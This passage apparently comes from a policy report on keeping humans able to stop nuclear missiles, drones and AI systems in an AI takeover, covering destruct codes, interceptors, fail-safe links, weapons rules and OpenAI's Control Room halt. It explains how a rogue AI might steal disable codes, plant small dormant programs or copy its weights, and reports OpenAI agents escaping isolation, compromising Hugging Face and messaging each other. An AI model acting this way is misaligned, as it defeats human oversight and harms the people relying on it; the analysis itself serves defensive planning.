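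Frankel had spies and disobedient officers in mind, but his separation of powers also works well against an AI that has taken over one launch centre or the communications of one squadron. The AI might fire missiles, but different people would hold the destruct codes somewhere else. It could silence the circuits that report a launch from inside the launch centre, but satellites would still detect the rockets' heat.

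Frankel also proposes protecting each code by splitting it between several centres, much as secret sharing splits an unlock code between ministers. For example, any two of three centres might be enough to rebuild the code. The missile could also combine the fragments itself, after receiving them from different transmitters.

An AI can defeat a destruct system by stealing the code, which would let it destroy missiles the government meant to launch, or by blocking the signal. Splitting the code makes theft harder but blocking easier. Suppose the code is split among three centres, and the AI has an independent 5% chance of taking over each one. Taking over a centre lets the AI copy that centre's fragment and stop the centre from sending it.

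| Centres needed to send the code | Chance the AI can steal the code | Chance the AI can block the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 14% | 0.01% |
| Any two | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14% |

The 5% is invented, but other low figures would give a similar pattern. Requiring two of the three is a sensible compromise if the centres are independent, which they would not be if they all ran the same software. The relay satellites are another shared weakness, since an AI that controlled them could block the signal without interfering with the centres.

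The design is weakest at the top of the chain of command, where Frankel gave the authority to launch missiles and the authority to destroy them to the same people, because nobody else should be able to cancel a president's order. An AI with delegated launch authority would then hold the destruct authority too. A government worried about this could let a second group of people destroy missiles that the AI had launched, but it would have to define their power narrowly, or they could veto every nuclear strike.

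A destruct system would help most when an AI had deceived the president, because locks and safety switches do little in that case. Frankel noted that being able to destroy a country's own missiles in flight would give its leaders about 20 more minutes to find out whether an attack was real. If no warheads landed where the warning had predicted, the president could destroy the missiles already in the air. By then, though, the target country would have seen them coming and might have fired back.

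### Use in wartime

A president who orders a real strike does not want anyone, especially the enemy, to cancel it. Frankel's solution was a disable code, a separate number that permanently switches off the destruct device. In peacetime and during a crisis, the missiles would respond to the destruct code. Once leaders had made an irreversible decision to attack, the control centre could send the disable code, either before the order to fire or after the launch, making any stolen destruct codes useless. Leaders who had launched based only on a warning would withhold the disable code so that they could still change their minds.

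This answers General Power's objection fairly well, but it gives a rogue AI an obvious reason to steal the disable codes. An AI that had them could send them as it fired the missiles, and nobody could then switch the destruct devices back on by radio. Frankel suggested keeping the disable codes high in the chain of command even when commanders further down held launch codes. The disable codes would also need at least as much protection as the launch codes, and preferably a different kind. Storing them on paper in a safe would be better than keeping them in a computer file.

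Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they were extremely uncomfortable with destruct devices, mainly because these would make the weapons more complicated and less reliable. They disliked coded locks even more. A lock stops a commander from firing, whereas a destruct device acts only after the commander has finished the job of launching the missile.

Leaders might also take more risks if they could destroy missiles after launch. Frankel acknowledged that a president who could abort a strike might "play chicken" with nuclear weapons, launching missiles as a threat and meaning to destroy them before they landed, but he thought 40 years of nuclear history made this unlikely. It is more plausible that a president who was unsure about a warning would launch immediately and plan to decide later whether to abort. The other side would have no way of knowing that the launch was provisional.

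Frankel expected most of the cost to come from launching the satellites and fitting an antenna and receiver into each re-entry vehicle. The electronics were already conventional in 1990. Cruise missiles would need far less redesign. He also conceded that putting coded locks on the Navy's weapons, which had none at the time, would be much cheaper than building a destruct system. The Navy has since added locks to its submarine missiles.

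### Allen and Levin's proposal

Frankel asked both governments to study the idea. Three decades later, Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, revived it. They want the Pentagon to include a way to disarm warheads after launch in Sentinel, the programme to replace the Minuteman III. A one-way radio link would let the president abort a strike after an accident, or if the two sides reached an agreement while the missiles were in the air.

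Ground stations, ships or satellites could send a disabling signal to the missile during boost, and radio still works while the warhead coasts through space. As the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, a layer of hot ionised gas blocks radio for most of the last minute, leaving only a few seconds before detonation when a signal could get through. During boost, the signal could make the rocket blow itself up or steer into outer space. Once the engines have stopped, the missile can no longer change course much, and disarming the warhead becomes the main option.

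Satellite navigation signals carry about 50 bits a second, which Allen and Levin consider more than enough. One of Frankel's 32-bit codes would take less than a second to send at that speed. Allen and Levin argue that officials have underestimated for decades how well engineers can protect such a link from an enemy. Their argument is persuasive for the radio signal, which modern cryptography protects well, but less so for the computers at either end.

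Their suggestion to program the codes immediately before launch would be unwise against an AI. It is meant to keep the key secret from an enemy who has studied the design, but an AI that had taken over the computers that prepared the launch could choose the key itself and tell nobody. Codes that technicians had loaded earlier by hand would be safer.

Allen and Levin acknowledge one large assumption, that nobody has tampered with the missile's microchips. Sandia National Laboratories makes many of the chips for American nuclear weapons under heavy guard, and newer design methods could improve security further. But a hidden fault in the destruct receivers would be a common-cause failure. It might go unnoticed until someone needed the receivers, since crews cannot test them by blowing up working missiles.

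### Shooting missiles down

If the owner cannot destroy a missile, the country under attack can try to shoot it down. The owner's defences would probably not help. The United States, for example, has 44 interceptors for ICBMs in Alaska and California, along the paths that missiles from countries like North Korea would take towards it. They would be badly placed to intercept American missiles flying the other way.

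Those interceptors belong to the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, which attacks warheads while they coast through space. Satellites and radars track the warhead, and a rocket carries a "kill vehicle" about 1.4 metres long towards the point where it should meet the warhead. The kill vehicle then has to find the warhead with its own heat sensors and destroy it by ramming it, without any explosive.

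Midcourse is the longest phase, so it leaves time for more than one attempt, but decoys also work best then. There is almost no air to slow a metal-coated balloon, so it follows the same path as a warhead. The missile could release dozens of balloons and hide the warhead inside one of them. Defenders would have to shoot at every object that might be real. The American Physical Society expects them to fire four or five interceptors at each, so 44 interceptors would be enough for eight to eleven objects.

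The system hit its target in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024. Only two of those targets flew as far and fast as an ICBM, and in every successful test the military chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark sky. When testers used decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to look for the difference.

Nobody has tested the system against several missiles at once. In the test that Wasserbly describes in *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says*, the military fired a salvo of two interceptors, about 50 seconds apart, at a single target.

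The Missile Defense Agency has improved some parts of the system. In December 2023, soldiers in California launched an interceptor with an upgraded kill vehicle (Cutshaw, 2023, *100th Missile Defense Brigade integral to MDA flight test*). In June 2025, a large radar in Alaska tracked a live target resembling an ICBM for the first time (Hair, 2025, *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)*). The military built that radar to tell warheads from decoys, which is harder than tracking.

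The Pentagon planned to buy 21 improved interceptors, called Next Generation Interceptors, for use from 2028. Each would carry several kill vehicles and cost more than half a billion dollars. Motor problems have since delayed the programme by 18 months, according to Novelly (2026), in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*.

Sankaran and Fetter, two scholars of security policy, blame many of these problems on haste. The George W. Bush administration saw North Korea as an imminent threat and deployed the system before the technology was ready. The American Physical Society says that most interceptors went into their silos before their design had passed an intercept test.

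The last chance to intercept a warhead comes in the terminal phase, after the atmosphere has slowed the lighter decoys. This phase lasts less than a minute, so interceptors have to be based close to whatever they protect. The Army designed its THAAD system to protect areas about the size of a military base from shorter-range missiles. THAAD would need a much faster interceptor to catch an ICBM's warhead, and a great many sites to cover a whole country. The Navy's Aegis system destroyed an ICBM-range target in November 2020, but in midcourse and under very favourable conditions.

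### Interceptors in space

Hitting a missile during boost, while its rocket is still burning, would stop it before it released its warheads and decoys. The flame also makes the missile easy to see. But an interceptor has only three to five minutes to reach a missile that may be deep inside another country. Sankaran and Fetter propose putting interceptors on drones near North Korea. These drones could not reach Russian or Chinese missiles, which Sankaran and Fetter consider an advantage because neither country would feel threatened. That limited reach would also make the drones useless if an AI took over one of the large arsenals.

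Satellites in low orbits can fly over any country, but they spend most of their time out of reach of any given launch site. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses costs for Congress, estimated that a national missile defence of the kind President Trump has ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, mostly for interceptors in space. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* explains that firing two shots at each of ten missiles takes 20 interceptors within range, and keeping 20 there at all times takes 7,800 in orbit. Air resistance would bring each one down after about five years, so the country would need some 30,000 over two decades. The space layer alone would cost $743 billion, or $74 billion for each missile it could engage at once.

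The sooner a missile burns out, the more interceptors are needed in orbit to stop it. The American Physical Society calculated that stopping one of North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 missiles would take at least 400 interceptors. The solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns out sooner and would take at least 1,600. Stopping ten missiles launched together would take about 4,000 interceptors for the Hwasong-15 and 16,000 for the Hwasong-18. The Minuteman III also uses solid fuel and finishes boosting in about three minutes.

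Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, reached similar totals with a different model, which Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller devised in 1990. They found that a useful constellation would need from several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat. Numbers like these are no longer far-fetched, since the Starlink internet network has more than 10,000 satellites. Lair, Lewis and Stein still call such a system an "expensive yet brittle defense", because Russia and China could easily develop ways around it.

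The American Physical Society's figures are also based on interceptors that fire almost automatically, which would leave people little time to check whether a rocket was a missile or a satellite launch. A government that feared losing control of its weapons to an AI would be building another large weapon system that fires with little human judgement.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

Golden Dome is the Trump administration's plan for a national missile defence. President Trump's order of January 2025 called for protection against every kind of missile attack, including from Russia and China, but the first stage is much more modest. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that its priority was "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation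 attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders. The first stage will mainly connect existing systems, and newer technology is due in a second stage by 2035.

Space-based interceptors are still early in development. Twelve companies passed ground tests in the summer of 2026, and some of these tests involved sending sensor data to interceptors and running the engines. Flight tests begin in 2027, when the companies must show they can send an interceptor to a chosen place in space. Hitting a boosting missile would come later.

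DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that officials aim for a first working version of Golden Dome by summer 2028. The programme's deputy director said in November that its command system had "passed with flying colors" in several tests, but the Pentagon has published few details of those tests. Guetlein puts the total cost at $185 billion over ten years, far below the CBO's estimate, and says outsiders don't understand the design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on it. The two figures cover different periods and probably different systems, so they do not show which side is wrong.

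The programme's funding is also uncertain. Congress gave it nearly $25 billion in 2025, but Guetlein warned in August 2026 that a dispute over the next budget put the programme at risk. In November, the White House asked Congress to allow $5 billion more in spending on the programme under a stopgap budget, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed*.

### One missile or four hundred

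American missile defence has long been meant to handle a single stray missile. When Congress limited the programme to small attacks in 1999, officials took these to include an accidental or unauthorised launch of one or a few ICBMs by Russia or China. An AI that fired one missile would present the same problem, but a whole arsenal would far exceed the small attacks the programme was limited to.

The table compares the two methods, assuming that a destruct signal works on 99% of missiles, each interceptor hits as often as in tests (55%), and failures are independent. It also assumes one warhead per missile and no decoys, which makes the interceptors look more effective than they would be. The last column of the space row scales up the figure for one Hwasong-18.

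| | 1 missile | 10 missiles | 400 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that destruct signals stop them all | 99% | 90% | 2% |
| Transmitter power on Frankel's assumptions | Under 1 watt | Under 3 watts | Under 100 watts |
| Chance that ground-based interceptors stop them all, with four shots at each missile | 96% | 66% | None, as at least 356 get through |
| Interceptors needed in space | 1,600 | 16,000 | 640,000 |

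A destruct system copes with large launches far better than interceptors do, because each missile carries its own receiver and explosive. If the destruct signal were 99% reliable and a squadron of 50 missiles were launched, there would be about a 40% chance that any kept flying, and usually only one would. The 44 ground-based interceptors, each fired at a different missile, would hit about 24 of the 50. If all 400 missiles were launched, the destruct system would miss about four, which the interceptors might be able to handle.

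The 96% for a single missile is too high as well. It would be right only if the four interceptors failed independently, but if one kill vehicle mistakes a balloon for the warhead, the other three probably will too. An AI with many missiles could also explode the first warhead high above the atmosphere to blind the radars before the others arrived.

A government that had lost control of a missile could help defenders intercept it by telling them where it was heading, how many decoys it carried and what they looked like. Defenders lack this information, and the government could add it to Frankel's message, which would give the threatened country the missile's position and trajectory. Militaries guard such details closely because they would help an enemy defeat the rest of the arsenal, and a president would have perhaps 20 minutes to decide whether to reveal them.

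## Stopping drones and conventional missiles

It can be worth trying to shut down drones and conventional missiles even if some are certain to get through. Disabling 99% of 10,000 small drones would prevent most of the harm, leaving 100 that each carry a few kilograms of explosive. The same success rate against a nuclear force would leave enough missiles to destroy several cities.

Drones and conventional missiles are hard to disable because there are so many of them. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, or roughly 11,000 for every ICBM the United States has deployed. Soldiers keep these drones in vans, cellars and trenches, so nobody could visit each one to open a switch. The means of stopping them must either be inside each weapon already, as participants in RAND's exercises concluded about robots, or work on many weapons at once.

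Small drones also depend heavily on people. A typical battery lasts around half an hour, and soldiers have to charge it, attach the explosive and carry the drone to a launch point. An AI that took over a fleet's software could use only the drones that people had already prepared, unless it had robots or willing helpers. Officers could lock up the rest. Weapons already in the air would be harder to stop, as would missiles that crews have loaded into launchers an AI can fire.

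### Abort commands and lost links

Some conventional weapons already accept an abort command, which orders a weapon in flight to break off its attack. Operators can call off the final dive of Israel's Harop, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. Controllers can redirect newer Tomahawk cruise missiles to a different target by satellite link. But nobody can redirect or destroy the Anglo-French Storm Shadow cruise missile once an aircraft has released it.

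The Air Force's old objection to destruct devices on nuclear missiles was that an enemy might learn to use them. This objection is weaker for conventional weapons, because a navy can tolerate losing a few Tomahawks if an enemy steals the code. The navy can also test the abort command often, as crews do with the destruct devices on test missiles.

If the link fails, the abort command cannot arrive and the weapon does whatever its designers programmed it to do. Large reconnaissance drones usually circle or fly home, but this can fail too. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link during a test in Maryland and flew 23 miles into the restricted airspace around Washington. The Navy blamed a software fault that kept the aircraft from following its lost-link instructions. A year earlier, operators in Afghanistan had lost control of a Reaper, a much larger drone,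 and the Air Force sent a fighter to shoot it down before it left the country's airspace. No air force could do this for thousands of stray drones.

### A signal to keep going

Designers can make a weapon stand down unless it keeps receiving a signal, which is the reverse of an abort command. This fail-safe design follows the same rule as the bomber crews, who turned for home unless they heard the "go" word.

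Letting a drone fly longer without a signal makes it less vulnerable to interference but slower to stop. Suppose a drone flies for 20 minutes and is due to receive a signal every minute, and interference blocks each signal with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. If a single missed signal ended the flight, about 1% of drones would complete it, compared with 89% if it took three misses in a row. But under the three-miss rule, drones would keep flying for about three minutes after people deliberately stopped transmitting. In that time a drone flying at 100 km/h covers 5 km, and a cruise missile at 800 km/h covers 40 km. Real jamming tends to get worse near the target, so the misses would cluster and fewer drones would complete the flight than these figures suggest.

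Requiring weapons to receive a signal in order to work is well suited to countering an AI takeover, because people could disable the weapons without finding them or sending them anything. They would only have to shut off the transmitter, if necessary by cutting its power. The AI could try to send the signal itself from another transmitter. To prevent this, a person could enter a new code every day from a machine with no network connection. The circuit that checks the code should also be separate from the drone's main computer. Otherwise, an AI that could rewrite the drone's software could remove the check.

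### Preset limits and self-deactivation

Limits on how long and where a weapon can operate do not require a communications link. Crews can give Britain's Brimstone missile an area to search, and it destroys itself if it finds no target there. Storm Shadow compares its camera image with a stored picture of the target and can fly to a preset crash point if they do not match.

Time limits are more robust than area limits because a drone often works out its position from satellite navigation signals, which an enemy can block or imitate. The drone might then leave its permitted area while its computer still calculated that it was inside. Neither limit prevents an attack within the permitted time and area. An AI that planned the missions could set wide limits, so a person should set both limits when arming the weapon, preferably using a timer that software cannot change for the time limit.

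A weapon can self-destruct by blowing itself up, or self-deactivate by becoming inert, usually because a battery it needs runs down. The best-established standard is for landmines. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, requires that at most 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must deactivate mines that don't explode, so that at most one in 1,000 of all the scattered mines still works after 120 days. If the failures are independent, the backup has to work on 99% of the mines that fail to explode.

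Under the same standard, 10 of 10,000 drones would remain usable, which is tolerable for weapons of this size. But the deadlines would have to be far shorter, because an attack drone completes its mission in minutes. A dead battery disables a drone only until someone recharges it, so designers would need a part that fails permanently.

### Jamming

A jammer drowns out radio signals with noise. It can interrupt the operator's link, the satellite navigation signals or both, and one jammer can affect every drone in range. If an AI were steering the drones from a distance, jamming would cut its link to them. Jamming would also block an abort command, so people should send one before they start jamming.

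Jamming, a broken antenna and a deliberate silence can be indistinguishable from inside the weapon, so designers have to choose the same response for all three.

| Why the signal stopped | If the weapon stands down | If the weapon carries on |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy is jamming it | The attack fails | The attack continues |
| Its owners have switched off the transmitter | It stops, as they wanted | It attacks anyway |
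| A part has broken | The attack fails | It may hit a target its owners no longer want hit |

A military under heavy jamming has good reason to choose the option in the last column, but such a weapon will also carry on when its own side tries to stop it. Encryption lets the weapon verify that a stop order is genuine, but doesn't help if the order never arrives. Designers may also have the weapon ignore its receiver during the final dive to prevent enemy interference.

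### Drones in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine have moved towards drones that can work without a radio link. The operator often picks a target on a video screen, and software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming is strongest. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army is unlikely to give up that gain so that it can recall its drones.

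Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 used the same principle over a longer distance. Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from trucks parked near the bases and hit strategic bombers, which are part of Russia's nuclear force. According to the service, when some drones lost their signal, they switched to AI and continued along a planned route, and their warheads went off automatically at the chosen targets. Once a drone had lost contact, its operators could no longer call off its attack.

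Russia appears to have gone further. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) cites the V2U, a drone that reportedly selects and attacks targets without a radio link. Much of the public information about it comes from Ukrainian military intelligence, which has examined wreckage but also has an interest in publicising the threat. Wreckage can show which computer and cameras were on board, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the drone chose a target without help.

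Both sides also use drones that the operator controls through a thin optical fibre, which trails behind the drone for many kilometres. Jammers cannot interrupt the signal in the fibre, and the operator can steer the drone away until the moment of impact, so a drone can resist jamming and remain under control. But these drones would offer little protection if an AI took over the operator's computer, because nobody else could jam them.

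### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A working link does not help if the people supervising the weapon cannot judge in time whether to stop it. Patriot, an American air-defence system, can detect, classify and fire at a target automatically while a crew supervises. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

1. Early on March 23, a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars.
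2. On March 24, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a missile at the radar and damaged it. Nobody was hurt.
3. On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had reported a ballistic missile.

The British board of inquiry into the first case found several causes. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification equipment, which should have answered Patriot's electronic challenge, had most likely failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

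The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. According to the board, if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

Commanders then ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch unless a person acted first. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, the Hornet was shot down after a ballistic missile appeared on the screens and an officer ordered the launchers made ready in case the crew needed them. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, before the officer had decided whether to fire.

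According to the Defense Science Board's 2005 report, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during 30 days of operations in which Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every real target. If the system mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would still produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that always trusted it would be wrong nearly a third of the time.

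The board called for better identification equipment, a shared picture of the airspace and more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the Army, later argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. A drone system with an abort button would also be fully automatic in effect if the button's operator saw only what the AI reported.

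### US Directive 3000.09

The main American rules on stopping such weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must complete engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If a weapon cannot do so, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing. Operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. The department's general principles for AI also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

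The directive does not set a deadline for deactivation or prescribe what a weapon does when it loses its link. A drone that kept operating through jamming could comply as long as it stayed within its limits. The directive lists jamming as a cause of failure, but says that minimising failure does not mean never engaging targets.

Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon twice, before development and before the military starts using it. Several exceptions matter here:

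- A weapon that homes in on a target chosen by an operator counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even if nobody can recall it. Most of the link-free drones in Ukraine would probably qualify. The V2U, if the reports are right, would not.
- Defences that protect bases or ships from sudden attacks are also exempt if an operator supervises them and they fire at equipment rather than people. This seems to cover Patriot when it defends a base against missiles.
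- The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive's glossary describes a supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In theory, the Patriot crews could do this.

The directive's text dates from January 2023, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed it as the latest version in March. In *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the campaign group Human Rights Watch says that a Pentagon AI memo of January 2026 apparently dropped the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive still contains those words.

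President Trump then ordered a revision on June 5. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year afterwards. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the deadline fell in early September, but no new version appears to have been published by early December.

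The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also tells agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable military AI without the government's knowledge and approval. This removes one way an intruder might switch off American weapons in a war. But a developer who discovered that its model was misbehaving inside a weapon would also have to convince officials before stopping it.

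Members of Congress have worried about the speed of the revision. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon to ask how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops. He warned that adversaries might trigger such incidents by manipulating systems the military had adopted hastily. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would require ways to stop autonomous weapons, but according to the Arms Control Association, it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them.

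CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and picks targets should count as a weapon. The current directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so its rules on deactivation might not cover targeting software, even if that software supplied targets to hundreds of drones. CSIS's definition would help in an AI emergency because stopping the software could prevent many attacks.

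### The Geneva talks

Shutdown requirements have also appeared in drafts of an international agreement. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) met in Geneva under the CCW to work out possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Under the December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), states should ensure that such weapons allow timely deactivation "and/or" have a built-in way to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

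| | US directive, 2023 | Geneva draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time and area | Must match the commander's intentions | Limits on both, and on the number and types of targets |
| Stopping the weapon | Clear procedures for deactivating functions | Timely deactivation, a built-in mechanism or both |
| Changes to the mission | New tests after software changes | The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without a person |
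| Legal force | Binding within the US military | None |

The words "and/or" are important because they would allow a state to build a drone that nobody can recall, provided that it eventually destroys or deactivates itself. This is probably the strictest rule that countries facing heavy jamming would accept, and it would still limit how long an AI could use a drone that people had lost control of. The rule against weapons changing their own missions is just as important, because without it an AI could extend its own time limit.

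The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes which parts of the report Russia, the United States and others had weakened. The report still affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, but it no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability and reliability. Human Rights Watch does not list the shutdown clause among the cuts, but this is only weak evidence that the clause survived. Even if it did, it would be weaker without the reference to design, because engineers have to build a self-destruct device into a weapon before anyone can use the device.

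Governments also disagree about what human control requires. Turkey told the September session that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to another United Nations transcript. On that reading, a drone that finishes its attack without a link would be acceptable if a person had authorised the mission.

By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty, including 70 of the CCW's members, a majority. On November 21, the members agreed to start talks aimed at regulating these weapons by 2028, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the reluctant countries include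 those that already have the technology. A shutdown rule would most need to cover those countries' weapons.

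## Cutting the AI off instead of the weapons

Shutting down the AI's computers, or cutting the links between them and the missiles, would leave a country's nuclear deterrent working, so its government would not have to persuade rivals to disarm at the same moment. This makes most sense when the AI runs in a few known places and has not yet sent a launch order. It makes much less sense once the AI has copied itself elsewhere, because people may never find all the copies, whereas missiles stay in their silos and their owner knows how many there are.

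Suppose, again only for illustration, that people have a 95% chance of stopping the AI at each place where it is running, independently of the others. If it runs in 20 data centres, they have a 36% chance of stopping every copy. That is higher than the 1.8% chance of disabling all 400 missiles with a method that works on 99% of them, but failure would be much worse, because a single surviving copy with the launch codes could fire all 400. If a surviving copy always did so, the AI would fire an average of 20 missiles (5% of 400) even if it ran in only one data centre, compared with four if people tried to disable the missiles instead.

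Cutting the AI off also has to happen earlier than disabling the weapons. People can disable a missile until it leaves its silo, but once crews have accepted a launch order, cutting the AI off prevents only further orders.

### Unplugging a network or a data centre

The simplest local measure is to disconnect the command network from everything outside it. If the AI runs in a distant data centre and works through one of those connections, it loses access as soon as someone unplugs the cable. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that even a superintelligence would have to operate within the limits of computation, information theory and physics. It could not send a signal through an unplugged cable, though it might persuade someone to plug the cable back in.

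Isolation does not stop a copy of the AI that is already inside the network, or an ordinary program that the AI has left there to act later. A launch order is very short, so such a program could be far smaller than the AI itself and much harder to find.

Operators would also have to be careful about which cables they cut. As in the Wyoming outage, losing the lines to the missiles would leave crews unable to cancel a false launch command, and in a state with a fail-deadly system, it could help set off retaliation. Cutting only the command network's outside connections would be safer, but operators would need an accurate map of the network, drawn up before the emergency.

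Cutting all power to a computer stops it, whatever software it runs. Large data centres have backup batteries and diesel generators, so switching off the supply from outside may not stop the AI for hours or days. Staff in the building would have to shut down the backup power too. Military command centres also have their own generators. If the AI runs on the same machines as the early-warning software, cutting the power would shut down both.

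Governments can rehearse both measures, which is a practical advantage over a central switch for missiles. A military could disconnect one command post on a quiet day and check whether its officers could still receive orders, without disarming any weapons.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

AI companies can also stop a model on their own computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system of that name, which tracks the company's research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

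1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model at work. If it finds a problem, it can raise an alarm or pause the job.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the computers that run the model check whether the job still has permission, and refuse.

The delay occurs because those computers store recent permissions for a short time instead of checking again at every request. OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. Researchers do not have to write a stop function into each of their programs, because the system that runs the model does the check.

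The system is fail-safe. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the computers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers. An intruder could use this to halt OpenAI's most advanced research, but the company would lose only working time.

A 35-second halt is well within the two minutes that Minuteman crews need to launch. But it is far too slow if it starts only when the AI sends a launch order, because sending the order takes a fraction of a second. Someone has to decide to stop the AI while it is still trying to get into the command network. An incident in September 2026 suggests that this decision may take much longer than the halt.

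日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how long OpenAI took to stop an AI agent in training. On September 20, the agent exploited a badly configured part of its environment to send questions to a chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the case three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers.

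Sending questions to a chatbot is a minor breach, and reviewers would presumably act faster if they saw an AI trying to get launch codes. Even so, the 15 minutes allowed for detection are more than seven times as long as a Minuteman launch takes. OpenAI's monitors now stop a job automatically, without waiting for a person, if they detect that the model has reached the internet. A system guarding nuclear command would need the same kind of automatic halt, and its operators would have to accept false alarms.

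### Copies running elsewhere

Control Room works only on computers that check with it. If an AI copied its weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up most of a trained model, to another company's machines, the software there would not be set up to check with OpenAI. The same is true for models built by other developers and for any model whose developer has published the weights. Even within OpenAI, the system covers research jobs, and the company has a separate way to withdraw a model from its public services.

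If an AI had broken into another organisation's computers but was still running at OpenAI, a halt would work because the AI would stop sending instructions. The distinction between breaking into a computer and running on it matters for an incident in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's models got around the controls isolating them during a cybersecurity test, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

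The agents left messages for one another and reached the internet through an internal service for fetching software packages, 日本時事新聞 reports. The service became unstable and went down on July 4, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident on July 5.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes what the company changed. While a model is in training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and cuts the training computers off from the internet. Once employees start using the model for everyday work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, and OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour. The model would then have more ways to try to copy itself elsewhere.

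### Vermeer's three options

If copies of an AI were running all over the world, no company and no single power cut could stop them. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines what the United States could do in that case. Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread around the world or is about to, and that it poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people or to the continuity of the US government.

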